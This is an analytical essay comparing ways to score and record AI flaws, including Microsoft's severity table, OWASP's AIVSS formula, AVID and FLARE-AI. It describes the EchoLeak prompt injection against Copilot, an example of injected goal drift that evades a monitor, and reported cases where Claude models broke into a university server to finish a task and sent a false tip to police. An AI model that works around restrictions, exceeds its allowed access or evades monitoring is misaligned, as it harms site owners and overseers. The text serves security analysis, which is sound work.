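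| The content of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |
| The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |

This distinction is sensible, because discovering that a hospital trained a model on a particular patient's file is worse than discovering that a developer used a particular public web page. But an outside researcher usually doesn't know how Microsoft has classified a training set or a model, and so can't check the rating. Microsoft also counts these attacks only if the attacker can reach a "sufficient" level of confidence or accuracy, and it gives no figure for either.

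Some of the ratings seem to reflect Microsoft's own interests. Microsoft rates copying a confidential model as Critical, but reconstructing confidential training records, which may be about other people, as only Important. The reconstruction rating is the same whether the attacker recovers one record or a million, so it is hard to justify the lower rating by arguing that a record is only a fragment while a copied model is a complete asset.

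Microsoft has also changed what its table covers. The 2023 version had a category for poisoning a model or its training data, which the current version no longer appears to include. The 2023 version also listed system prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability, but Microsoft now says it isn't one. A company can revise its own triage rules freely, but users of a shared scheme would need to know which version a rating came from.

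Microsoft does not rate the severity of problems with a model's content. It lists eleven kinds, including help with chemical or biological weapons, election misinformation, hate speech and unfair treatment of demographic groups. For each report, it decides only whether the problem is in scope for investigation, considering how detailed the response is, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the system. It calls the area "emerging" and says it gives no severity ratings "at this stage", so it may add them later.

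Microsoft probably also has a deeper reason for leaving content unrated. Its other ratings depend on what an attacker can take from somebody else or do in their name, and a person who asks for hateful text and receives it has done neither. To rate content, Microsoft would have to compare harms as different as biased hiring advice and instructions for a weapon, and it has no common measure for them. Still, it is odd that working out that a public web page was in a training set is rated Low, while a model that gives out weapons information unavailable elsewhere has no rating.

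### How AIVSS works

OWASP's design is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). OWASP presented a draft at a conference in late 2025. It expected to publish version 1.0 in 2026, according to AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025). Version 0.8 came out on 19 March, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026) by Ken Huang, one of the project's leaders. It still appears to be the latest version.

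OWASP argues that an agent's capabilities multiply the damage from an ordinary vulnerability. It gives the example of an SQL injection with a CVSS score of 8.0 in a passive reporting tool. The same flaw is much worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

An analyst starts with a CVSS version 4.0 base score and then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors:

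| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in sandboxes or on non-critical tasks | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful tools |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for retrieval and questions | Natural language drives planning and tool use |
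| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Full record of its decisions | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
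| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on different roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination |
| Self-modification | Fixed | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The analyst adds up the ten values and calculates an uplift, which OWASP calls the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS):

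`AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier`

The first term is the gap between the CVSS score and the maximum of 10. The other two determine how much of that gap the uplift fills. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if there is no known exploit. The final score is:

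`AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor`

The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. Unless the analyst has a reason to choose otherwise, the multiplier is 0.97 and the mitigation factor is 1.00. OWASP argues that the multiplier's default should be high because an exploit against an agent is often just text, and because attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack.

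In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running online assistant through prompt injection. The assistant then gives inaccurate answers without alerting the monitoring system. OWASP gives this a CVSS score of 2.1, which is Low. It gives the assistant 1 each for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, 0.5 for autonomy, and 0 for the rest. The calculation is:

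1. The factor sum is 6.5.
2. The gap is 10 − 2.1 = 7.9.
3. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98.
4. The final score is (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1.

AIVSS uses the same severity bands as CVSS, so the vulnerability goes from Low to High. When the uplift is much larger than the base score, OWASP advises teams to focus on restricting the agent, for example with fewer tools or a shorter memory, rather than on a patch. This is good advice for prompt injection, which no patch can yet fully prevent.

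### Testing the formula

A little algebra makes the formula's behaviour clearer. With a factor sum of 6.5, a multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation, it simplifies to:

`AIVSS = 6.3 + 0.37 × CVSS`

Even a vulnerability with a base score close to 0 therefore gets about 6.3, and each additional CVSS point adds only about a third of a point. If an agent has a factor sum of 9.5, the lowest possible score is 9.2, so every vulnerability in it is rated Critical.

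OWASP's examples all have factor sums of 6.5 or more:

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting an agent that coordinates others | 9.4 (Critical) | 9.5 | 10.0 (Critical) |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 (Critical) | 9.0 | 9.9 (Critical) |
| Compromised software library | 9.3 (Critical) | 6.5 | 9.7 (Critical) |
| Access control violation | 8.7 (High) | 8.0 | 9.7 (Critical) |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 (High) | 7.5 | 9.3 (Critical) |
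| Cascading failures | 7.1 (High) | 8.0 | 9.4 (Critical) |
| Interference with a water treatment agent | 6.9 (Medium) | 7.5 | 9.2 (Critical) |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 (Medium) | 7.5 | 8.9 (High) |
| Missing logs | 5.3 (Medium) | 6.5 | 8.3 (High) |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 (Low) | 6.5 | 7.1 (High) |

The CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four bands, while the AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven of the ten rated Critical. High scores may be appropriate, since OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks. But an organisation with many capable agents would get few Medium scores and hardly any Low ones unless it could demonstrate mitigations, so the ratings would not help it much in deciding what to fix first.

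OWASP cautions that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank vulnerabilities, but the difference between 5 and 6 need not mean the same as the difference between 9 and 10. It also advises users to go by the severity band and ignore decimals within it, so 9.4 and 9.7 are equivalent. These are reasonable cautions about any severity score, but here they make the problem worse. If only the band matters, a user can't distinguish between seven of the ten examples, even though their CVSS scores ranged from Medium to Critical.

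The examples also don't support OWASP's claim that the uplift can significantly change the order of vulnerabilities. Apart from breaking a tie at the top, the uplift reorders only one pair, moving cascading failures a tenth of a point above identity impersonation, and both are Critical anyway. The order could change more if a company compares a very capable agent with a very limited one, but none of OWASP's examples involves a limited agent.

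The threat multiplier also changes little when attackers start using an exploit that was previously only a demonstration, which is when it should matter most. It rises from 0.97 to 1.00, which adds at most 0.3 to the score. In the goal-manipulation example, the score would go from 7.1 to 7.2. Security teams decide what to do today by distinguishing attacks that are under way from those that someone could carry out. That distinction still applies even though OWASP is probably right that an attacker can use a published prompt injection quickly.

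**Mitigations.** A strong mitigation can take the final score well below the CVSS score, which OWASP wrongly calls a "risk floor". The tool-misuse example, which has a CVSS score of 9.4, would fall from 9.9 to 6.6. Strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, so no vulnerability with it can score above 6.7 or be rated High or Critical. Lowering the score can be reasonable, because effective protection reduces risk, and CVSS users can make similar adjustments with the environmental metrics. But the result depends heavily on whether an analyst describes a protection as strong. OWASP calls the 0.67 value provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work.

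The goal-manipulation example depends on a questionable value for user interaction. OWASP sets it to Active because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue", but this metric doesn't count the attacker's own actions. With None, the CVSS score would be 6.3 instead of 2.1, and the AIVSS score would be 8.6. The uplift would shrink from 5.0 to 2.3, making OWASP's main example of a risk that comes from the agent rather than the underlying flaw much less striking. An analyst could perhaps choose Passive, for a CVSS score of 2.3, if other people have to read the assistant's answers, but OWASP doesn't give that reason.

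The other scoring choice is to give the assistant a full point for self-modification. Under OWASP's own definitions, an agent gets 1 if it can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code. The assistant in the example only changes its goal, which is closer to changing its own prompts and would earn 0.5. With the original CVSS score, using 0.5 instead of 1 would lower the AIVSS score from 7.1 to 6.7 and the rating from High to Medium.

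OWASP also does not make clear whether the factors describe the agent, the attack or the attacker, so two careful analysts could easily disagree about a score. In the impersonation example, a criminal uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive, and OWASP scores the autonomy and tools of the criminal's agent. In the software library example, OWASP gives the language factor 0 because language plays no part in the attack, even if the victim's agent takes all its instructions in natural language.

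OWASP's method can count the same agent connections twice. In the tool-misuse example, OWASP rates the impact on other systems as High because the agent is connected to internal development tools. It then gives the agent full points for tools and for multi-agent interaction, partly because of the same connections. This overlap is likely in other cases too, because OWASP instructs analysts to judge the CVSS impact on subsequent systems by everything the agent can reach through its tools and through other agents, which is also much of what the factors measure. If CVSS 4.0 already covers part of the extra damage, the case for a separate uplift is weaker.

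The formula also weights all ten factors equally, although OWASP separately lists the factors that matter most for each type of risk. For tool misuse, for example, OWASP lists autonomy and tools, but the formula gives an agent's memory the same weight.

Better evidence might settle some of these questions, but there is little so far. When OWASP asked its contributors to rank the ten risks in December 2025, they put access control violations first, followed closely by interference with critical systems and goal manipulation. Yet goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten worked examples. This may only mean that OWASP chose a mild case. The risks' average ratings differed by at most 31% of the available range. OWASP takes this as evidence that the risks are closely connected, but the averages would also be close if the contributors disagreed with one another.

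### One vulnerability under three ratings

EchoLeak is a good test case because it is a real vulnerability in a widely used assistant. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails, documents and other work data. The security company Aim Security found that an outsider could email an employee hidden instructions and, if Copilot later processed the email, could receive data from the employee's account. According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, the attacker could obtain anything in the model's context, including the chat history.

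Microsoft published the record for CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June 2025. It told Fortune (2025) that it had already fixed the vulnerability, that nobody had been affected, and that customers didn't need to do anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists two CVSS 3.1 scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 (Critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (High) from NVD. Microsoft and NVD agree that the attack works over a network, is not complex, needs neither privileges nor user interaction, and causes a High loss of confidentiality. Only Microsoft recorded a Low loss of integrity and damage beyond the vulnerable component. Aim Security described the result as a "complete compromise of Copilot data integrity". The analysts may have meant different things by integrity. An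 email that controls what an assistant does has altered the assistant's behaviour, but not necessarily any stored data.

The value for user interaction is also debatable. Press reports called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack, although TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* describes it as needing "(almost)" no user interaction. Promptfoo's *EchoLeak Zero-Click Data Exfiltration* describes Copilot processing the email as part of a user's later query. The victim didn't have to open the email or click anything, but did have to use Copilot.

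In version 4.0, the value Passive fits this well, because asking an assistant a question is ordinary use. No official version 4.0 score seems to be available, and *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists one as "pending analysis". If an analyst kept NVD's view that only confidentiality was at risk, the score would be 8.7 with no user interaction and 7.1 with passive interaction, both of which are rated High.

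Microsoft's severity table rates a prompt injection that exposes another user's data as Critical if the victim doesn't have to interact and Important otherwise. EchoLeak is this kind of injection, and Microsoft rated it Critical. That seems right, since the table's example of user interaction is a click, and asking Copilot a question is normal use.

Other Copilot records are harder to reconcile with the table. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists the same CVSS values as EchoLeak, with a score of 9.3 and a Critical rating. But STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) describes a complex attack that needs user interaction and has a CVSS score of only 5.3, and Microsoft still rated it Critical. If that vulnerability is a prompt injection, the table would suggest Important. Microsoft treats the table only as a guideline and may have had a good reason for the higher rating, but readers can't tell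 what it was from the rating alone.

**AIVSS.** OWASP requires a version 4.0 score, so an analyst has to use an unofficial one. The factor values also depend on details of Copilot that the public accounts of EchoLeak don't settle. A cautious analyst might give 0.5 each for autonomy, language, context, non-determinism, opacity and persistence, and 0 for everything else, making a factor sum of 3.0. A more severe analyst might give those six factors 1 each and add 0.5 each for tools and identity, making 7.0. With the default multiplier and no mitigation, the results are:

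| User interaction | CVSS 4.0 | AIVSS, factor sum 3.0 | AIVSS, factor sum 7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 (High) | 9.1 (Critical) | 9.6 (Critical) |
| Passive | 7.1 (High) | 7.9 (High) | 9.1 (Critical) |

The analysts' disagreement about Copilot's capabilities makes the difference between High and Critical if user interaction is passive, but doesn't change the severity band if there is no interaction. This is awkward for a system meant to measure how much those capabilities contribute, because the answer to an ordinary CVSS question determines whether they matter.

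The factor for tools is a poor fit too. OWASP scores this factor 0 if an agent's tools are read-only, presumably because the agent can't change or delete anything. But EchoLeak was dangerous because Copilot could read so much. An agent that can read every document in a company threatens confidentiality more than one that can read a single folder, yet both get 0.

Each of the three ratings also omits information a customer would want. A CVSS base score doesn't show how sensitive the data in a particular company's Copilot was, or which settings reduced the danger. Microsoft's one-word rating doesn't show the judgements behind it, including how easy Microsoft thought the attack was. An AIVSS score reflects Copilot's general capabilities but doesn't show which of them the attacker used. None of the three shows how often the attack worked, or that Microsoft had already fixed the service for everyone.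 EPSS also appears not to account for the fix. GCVE's copy of the record includes an EPSS estimate from November 2026, well over a year after the fix, that put the probability of exploitation within 30 days at about 7%.

### The vulnerability or its deployment

These differences stem from a disagreement about whether severity is a property of a vulnerability or of the environment where someone uses the vulnerable product. FIRST says in its CVSS 3.1 guidance that base metrics represent qualities "constant over time and across user environments", and it leaves each user's circumstances to the environmental metrics.

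A single base score works well for CitrixBleed 2, since the flaw is the same wherever an affected appliance runs as a gateway. It works less well for a language model. A phrase that makes a model follow instructions in a hostile document may produce only a strange answer in a chatbot with no tools, but could expose confidential mail in an email assistant. An analyst scoring the model alone would have to assume a particular deployment. This is the best argument for OWASP's approach, and it also supports Microsoft's decision to base severity on how a product uses a model's response.

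There is still good reason to keep the two apart, because a CVE record is for everyone who uses a product, and a score that includes one company's settings would mislead the others. In the case of EchoLeak, Aim Security says that Copilot's default configuration very probably left organisations at risk, but that they could have labelled sensitive data or stopped Copilot from using external emails. If a company had blocked external emails and counted this as strong mitigation, its AIVSS score would be 6.1, with no user interaction and the cautious factor values, compared with 9.1 for a company with the default settings. Both scores could be correct, but neither belongs in a public record without an explanation of the settings behind it. Even 6.1 might be too high for a company that had closed the only route Aim Security described.

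Suppliers also differ in how much they know about deployment. Microsoft designs and runs Copilot, so it can judge most of the ten factors itself, but the developer of an open-source agent framework can't know whether a customer will connect it to a weather service or a payment system.

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) includes still more of the setting in its score. It sorts AI failures into 29 groups using more than 1,200 incidents from public databases. It multiplies likelihood by impact, then adjusts the result for context, applicable regulation, technical exposure, deployment and the risk that remains after mitigation. It also simulates how much the score might vary. Using real incidents is an advantage over AIVSS, whose constants come from its designers' judgement. However, many AI incidents don't involve an attacker, so their frequency is weak evidence about how often someone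 will exploit a vulnerability. A score that depends on regulation could also differ between two countries for the same vulnerability in the same product. That may be useful to a compliance department, but it makes the score unsuitable for a shared record.

SSVC accounts for deployment differently, by having each organisation answer a series of questions that lead to an action. OWASP is drafting a version for AI agents, intended for use with AIVSS. The questions might include whether attackers are exploiting the vulnerability, whether the agent can act without approval, and whether its actions can be reversed. A hospital whose agent can change prescriptions might then disconnect it at once, while a museum that uses the same agent to answer questions about opening hours might wait for the next update. Neither would have to decide whether autonomy should count as much as memory in a severity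 score.

SSVC still requires judgement. For EchoLeak, CISA recorded no known exploitation and said an attacker could automate the attack. It first rated the technical impact "partial", according to the change log in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), and changed the rating to "total" three days later. The right answer depends on whether "total" refers to everything in Copilot's context or everything in the company's accounts. The available actions also need some thought, because existing trees for users are mostly about when to install a patch, and Copilot's customers had nothing to install. A tree for agents would need actions such as removing a tool, requiring approval or searching the logs. OWASP's plan to feed AIVSS bands into the tree would also be of limited use if most vulnerabilities were rated Critical.

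The ten factors could be more useful than the number OWASP calculates from them. If a security team learns that a vulnerable agent keeps its memory across sessions and acts without approval, it knows what to restrict, but it can't learn this from a score of 9.4. OWASP's guidance makes it optional to report the values behind a score, but its template for machine-readable reports requires all ten factors and the CVSS vector. If suppliers published those values as separate fields, customers could change any that differ in their own systems and ignore the formula if they didn't trust it.

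## The case for separate records of AI flaws

CVE, CVSS, AIVSS and the severity ratings in Microsoft's table all start from a security vulnerability. Some researchers think this is the wrong starting point for AI. Many serious AI failures hurt people without any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and often without an attack.

Suppose a company sells a model that ranks job applicants, and the model consistently marks down members of one ethnic group. No data leaks, nobody tampers with the model, and the service never goes down, so an analyst would have to rate all six CVSS impact metrics None, for a score of 0. But the reasons for having CVE still apply. Employers who use the model need a warning, the supplier needs a reason to correct it, and researchers who find the flaw separately need a way to tell they have found the same one.

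*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) describes a similar case. An independent auditor confirms a supplier's claim that a model is unbiased, and someone later finds bias against a group the auditor never examined. Users then have to change how they rely on the model, the supplier deserves a chance to fix it, and the auditor should test more groups next time. When there is no established way to report such problems, they tend to emerge through journalism, lawsuits or social media campaigns after the harm is done. Journalists, for example, uncovered the racial bias in COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

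Incident counts give this view some support. The AI Incident Database files 76 incidents under privacy and security, compared with 261 under system failures, 219 under discrimination and toxicity, and 109 under misinformation. Another 283 are under malicious actors and misuse, but using an AI tool to clone a voice for fraud, for example, is not an attack on the tool. The database relies heavily on news reports and sorts these incidents automatically, so the counts are a poor guide to how common each problem is. Still, they suggest that a list limited to security would leave out most of the AI incidents the public hears about.

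### Cataloguing harms

A US non-profit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, runs the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), the nearest equivalent of CVE for AI flaws. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* describes two ways of classifying a flaw. The "effect view" is for auditors and sorts flaws by what goes wrong. The "lifecycle view" is for developers and sorts them by stage of development, from understanding the business problem to deployment. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce the full effect view, which has three domains:

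| Domain | Categories |
|---|---|
| Security | Software vulnerability, supply chain compromise, over-permissive API, model bypass, exfiltration, data poisoning |
| Ethics | Bias and discrimination, explainability, user actions such as toxicity, misinformation |
| Performance | Data issues, model issues, privacy, safety |

Some placements are surprising. For instance, physical safety falls under performance, and model theft and ordinary software bugs both fall under security.

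AVID's *Base Classes* defines two kinds of record. A "vulnerability" describes a general failure in a dataset, a model or a whole system, and a "report" documents one occurrence of it. What AVID calls a vulnerability is often only an AI flaw. AVID grades reports by their quantitative evidence, and the lowest grade covers a judgement from one sample or a handful. In AVID's example, one vulnerability for gender bias has two reports, which measure the bias in different contexts with different datasets and metrics. Someone who measured the same bias in a third context could add a report without creating a new vulnerability record.

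A report from 2025 shows what AVID can record that CVE cannot. It describes a flaw in a public model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The model classifies the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. The report links to the model and files the flaw under ethics, with bias and group fairness as subcategories and deployment as the stage. A developer who uses the model to analyse film reviews could test for the problem in minutes. The report has no severity rating or fix, so the developer would have to decide what to do.

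Pispa and Halunen, in *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, find AVID's categories uneven. They consider environmental safety too broad and excessive queries too narrow, and they ask what the vulnerability is when a system merely lacks an overall explanation of its decisions. These criticisms are fair, but they seem wrong to say that AVID covers only model development and has no place for problems that arise after deployment, since deployment is a stage in AVID's lifecycle view and the film report is filed there.

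Their own taxonomy has three fields. The first is the phase that the vulnerability affects: development, training or deployment. The second lists which of seven attributes it undermines, which are accuracy, fairness, privacy, reliability, resiliency, robustness and safety. The third is the effect, on a scale of seven steps. At the first step the AI still performs correctly, at the second it runs at reduced capacity, and at the third it is unavailable. The other four depend on whether the attacker can direct the AI's actions and whether those actions stay within the system's normal bounds. Making a lending model misjudge applications at random is the fourth step, and choosing which applications it approves is the fifth. At the seventh, the attacker can run commands on the machine that hosts the AI.

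The second field is the most useful part, because it lets an analyst record a loss of fairness or safety without calling it a loss of integrity. The third field is less suited to flaws without an attacker, because most of its scale measures how much control an attacker gains. Pispa and Halunen do include unrepresentative training data among their examples, which a developer can cause by accident. They also apply the scale inconsistently. Their numbered list puts undirected actions within bounds at level 4, but their example of an altered stop sign puts the same effect at level 3. They say clearly that the level is not a severity rating. Disabling a car's collision avoidance is only level 3, and taking over its entertainment system could be level 7, though the first is far more dangerous.

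### Judging a system by its stated purpose

A list of harms doesn't determine when a mistake counts as a flaw. Thousands of messages getting past a spam filter may show only that it needs new training data, whereas an easy way to get any message past it is well worth reporting. Cattell and Ghosh point out that some errors deserve a public report even if they happen once, such as Google's image classifier labelling a Black person a gorilla.

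The proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure process would compare each report with the system's model card, the developer's written description of the system. The card would cover the complete system, including any filters around the model, and contain two additional statements. "Intent" is what the system is for, with measurable targets where possible. "Scope" excludes known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix within the next year.

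One example is a malware detector whose developer promises a false positive rate of 0.001 for any customer with more than 100 computers. If such a customer scans 10,000 harmless files, it should expect about ten false alarms, so a single false alarm is no evidence of a flaw. Thirty would be good evidence, because chance alone would almost never produce that many. The developer could still object that the customer had chosen unusually suspicious files.

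A person reporting a flaw supplies one or more sample inputs, the outputs that the system should not have produced, and an argument that these outputs breach the card. The developer checks that the samples show what the reporter claims, then decides whether the behaviour is within the scope and contrary to the intent. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the developer's confidential data, for example to check whether the thirty false alarms came from a biased sample. The reporting system would also keep the samples and rerun them periodically, in case a later version of the model brought the flaw back. CVE records have no field for a test that anyone can repeat in this way, and such a field would also be useful for security vulnerabilities in models.

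The proposal answers NVIDIA's argument that a model which behaves as trained has not failed, and does so well, because it makes the developer state in advance what counts as failure. Its weakness is that the developer also writes the model card, so a company that promises less will have fewer behaviors counted as flaws. One of the sample scope statements includes the line "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." Cattell and Ghosh acknowledge that there is no standard for model cards and that the card for Mistral's base model is too sparse for the process. An independent panel doesn't solve this, since it can only enforce what the developer wrote in the card.

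The film-review bias shows how much the choice of test matters. The model's developers have since listed it in the model card as a known problem. AVID still has a report of it, but under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure the developers could exclude it from scope if they had no plans to fix it. Users of the model might still see the warning in the card, but nobody could get the flaw officially recognized.

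### One report for any kind of flaw

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader approach in 2025, and *FLARE-AI* develops it into a working form. Ghosh is also a lead contributor to *FLARE-AI*, so the two proposals are not independent. Its definition of a flaw is close to the second half of CVE's definition of a vulnerability, but the policy in question can concern "safety, security, or other undesirable effects" of using an AI system, not just security. The definition therefore also covers problems such as biased hiring and false medical advice.

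The person reporting a flaw first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the normal process stops, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal, and the person is referred to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine whether the form is for an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which further fields appear.

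A report must have six fields and can have about thirty. Several of the optional fields have no equivalent in CVE, such as who was affected and which policy the behaviour may have breached. Severity has two ratings, one for individuals and one for society. The designers added the second after academics pointed out that some flaws, such as a chatbot flattering people, are minor for each user but serious across millions. The CVSS base metrics don't account for how many people use a system.

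More fields also create more chances for error. The sample report in *FLARE-AI* describes a researcher extracting weights from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but lists the affected system as GPT-3.5-Turbo. It also records that the flaw has caused real-world harm, although the researcher found it through testing. The report is only an illustration, but an automated system that used it to match flaws to products would warn users of the wrong model.

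### What is in use

Some of the proposals are much further along than others. The AI Incident Database is the largest established collection, but its records describe events rather than the flaws that caused them.

| Scheme | Main fields | Use by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AVID | Description, details, references, risk domain, subcategory, lifecycle stage | 277 reports added in its latest rebuild |
| AI Incident Database | Title, description, date, alleged deployer, people harmed or nearly harmed, system | 1,366 incidents in March 2026 |
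| Coordinated Flaw Disclosure | Sample inputs, unwanted outputs, argument that they breach the model card | Trial at a hacking conference in 2024 |
| FLARE-AI | Reporter, system, type of flaw, description, impact, time | Public demonstration that stores no reports |
| Pispa and Halunen's taxonomy | Lifecycle phase, attributes undermined, level of effect | Two worked examples from published research |

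In the conference trial at DEF CON 32, participants received detailed model cards, submitted statistical evidence and could take disputes to an independent panel. The trial shows that the process can work at an organised event with model cards written for the purpose, but it is much weaker evidence that companies would accept a panel's decisions about their commercial products.

AVID was small until recently. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its website. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced plans to release more reports every week or two, along with 277 new ones. Even so, in the year to October 2025, the CVE Program published about that many new records every two days.

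The new reports also partly weaken the case for a separate database, because many come from existing CVE records, including ones for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The three that Majumdar singles out are all conventional security problems: a path traversal, an authorisation bypass and a prompt injection that leads to code execution. Other reports come from automated tests of language models and are more likely to contain something CVE lacks.

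AVID has narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI, meaning generative models and the tools and applications around them. The film-review classifier and many hiring or lending models would probably no longer qualify, even though flaws in such models are among the clearest examples of serious flaws that CVE cannot record. AVID has also stopped adding new "vulnerability" entries because the field has not agreed on a definition of an AI vulnerability, so all new entries are currently reports.

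### A false tip to the police

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly during internal tests. Nobody had attacked the models or told them to cause harm. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026).

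Two of the cases need quite different records. In the first, described in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a public analysis tool on a university's website. It found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to read the script's own code, and discovered an injection flaw there. It then ran commands on the server to finish its calculations.

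A CVE record could describe this script well, at least if other organisations used the same software. The cause is familiar, the attack works over a network, and the impact on the server could be serious. The lack of a malicious attacker doesn't matter, because CVE's definition requires only that someone can exploit the weakness. But the record would list the university's script as the affected product, and it would have no obvious place for the other half of the problem, which is that a model with an ordinary task broke into a server to complete it.

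The second case is harder to fit into CVE. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip saying that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The site accepts tips from anyone, so Claude gained no new access, and the police found no breach of their systems. Its CVSS score would probably be 0.

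A flaw report could say a good deal more. The following table uses kinds of information that *FLARE-AI* lists in its comparison of reporting forms:

| Field | Entry for the false tip |
|---|---|
| System | Claude Haiku 4.5 in an automated internal test |
| Intended behaviour | Carry out example tasks without logging in or sharing personal information |
| What happened | Submitted an invented sighting to a police website |
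| Dates | Happened 18 July, discovered 28 September, police notified 7 October |
| Effect on systems | No known breach; the site marked the tip as spam |
| People affected | Police investigators and, potentially, the victim's family |
| Attacker | None |
| Response | Anthropic stopped the testing process, added a validation step and cut off internet access for internal tests |

The intended behaviour is the most revealing entry. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The flaw therefore lies partly in the test's design and partly in the model, which did not distinguish example text from a statement to the police. In Anthropic's reading of the transcript, Claude seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. A company that lets the same model fill in web forms for customers would want to know this,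 and could require a person to approve each submission.

The case also exposes weaknesses in the flaw-reporting schemes. Under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a report would succeed only if the model card made a promise covering invented statements on live websites. Pispa and Halunen's scale measures an attacker's control, so it could not rate a case that has no attacker. Someone filling in the form in *FLARE-AI* would probably answer that a person with bad intent could use the flaw, since a person could direct an agent to flood a police force with false tips. If they also decided that no harm had yet occurred, the form would classify the tip as a vulnerability, even though nobody had attacked anything.

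Better forms would not have revealed the case sooner, either, because the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and only Anthropic could connect it to a test. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", and that the White House has since told AI companies that they must report and correct security incidents. For flaws that appear only in a developer's own logs, a duty to report matters more than which database receives the report.

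### One list or several

A common objection to recording every kind of flaw together is that it blurs priorities. A security team that checks AVID for urgent problems may find a path traversal flaw that exposes the team's files to attackers listed next to a classifier that is biased against certain countries. Both matter, but to different people and on different timescales. A team that has to rank them in a single queue has no common measure of harm, which is the same problem Microsoft has with its unrated content.

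Different teams can still handle different reports from a shared list, though. A security team can filter AVID by domain. Majumdar also explains that AVID's own taxonomy is now one of several that users can apply, alongside CVSS scores, MITRE ATLAS techniques or an organisation's internal categories. With the form in *FLARE-AI*, the stated impact determines whether a report goes to a developer's security, privacy, safeguards or user support team. This sorting answers most of the objection if people fill in the impact field correctly, but it doesn't help a small company where one person does all four jobs.

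Another objection is that a separate database splits reporting. *FLARE-AI* surveys twelve existing reporting systems, which differ widely. OpenAI's security form has seven fields and MITRE ATLAS's has 53. Only three of the twelve systems allow anonymous reports. A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models may have to complete a different form for each company and more for the public databases. Many researchers post jailbreaks on social media instead.

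Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues for building on the existing infrastructure for this reason. The security company wants the CVE Program to cover backdoored models and poisoned datasets, which it says are outside the programme's traditional scope. It also supports a US government plan for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where operators of critical infrastructure would share information about threats. The paper does not specify what fields a record should have. It also overstates the gap, because the current CVE rules already cover some backdoored models. It is less clear whether the rules cover a model that was malicious from the start or a poisoned dataset on its own. The proposal concerns attacks, so it would not help the job applicants or the Philadelphia police.

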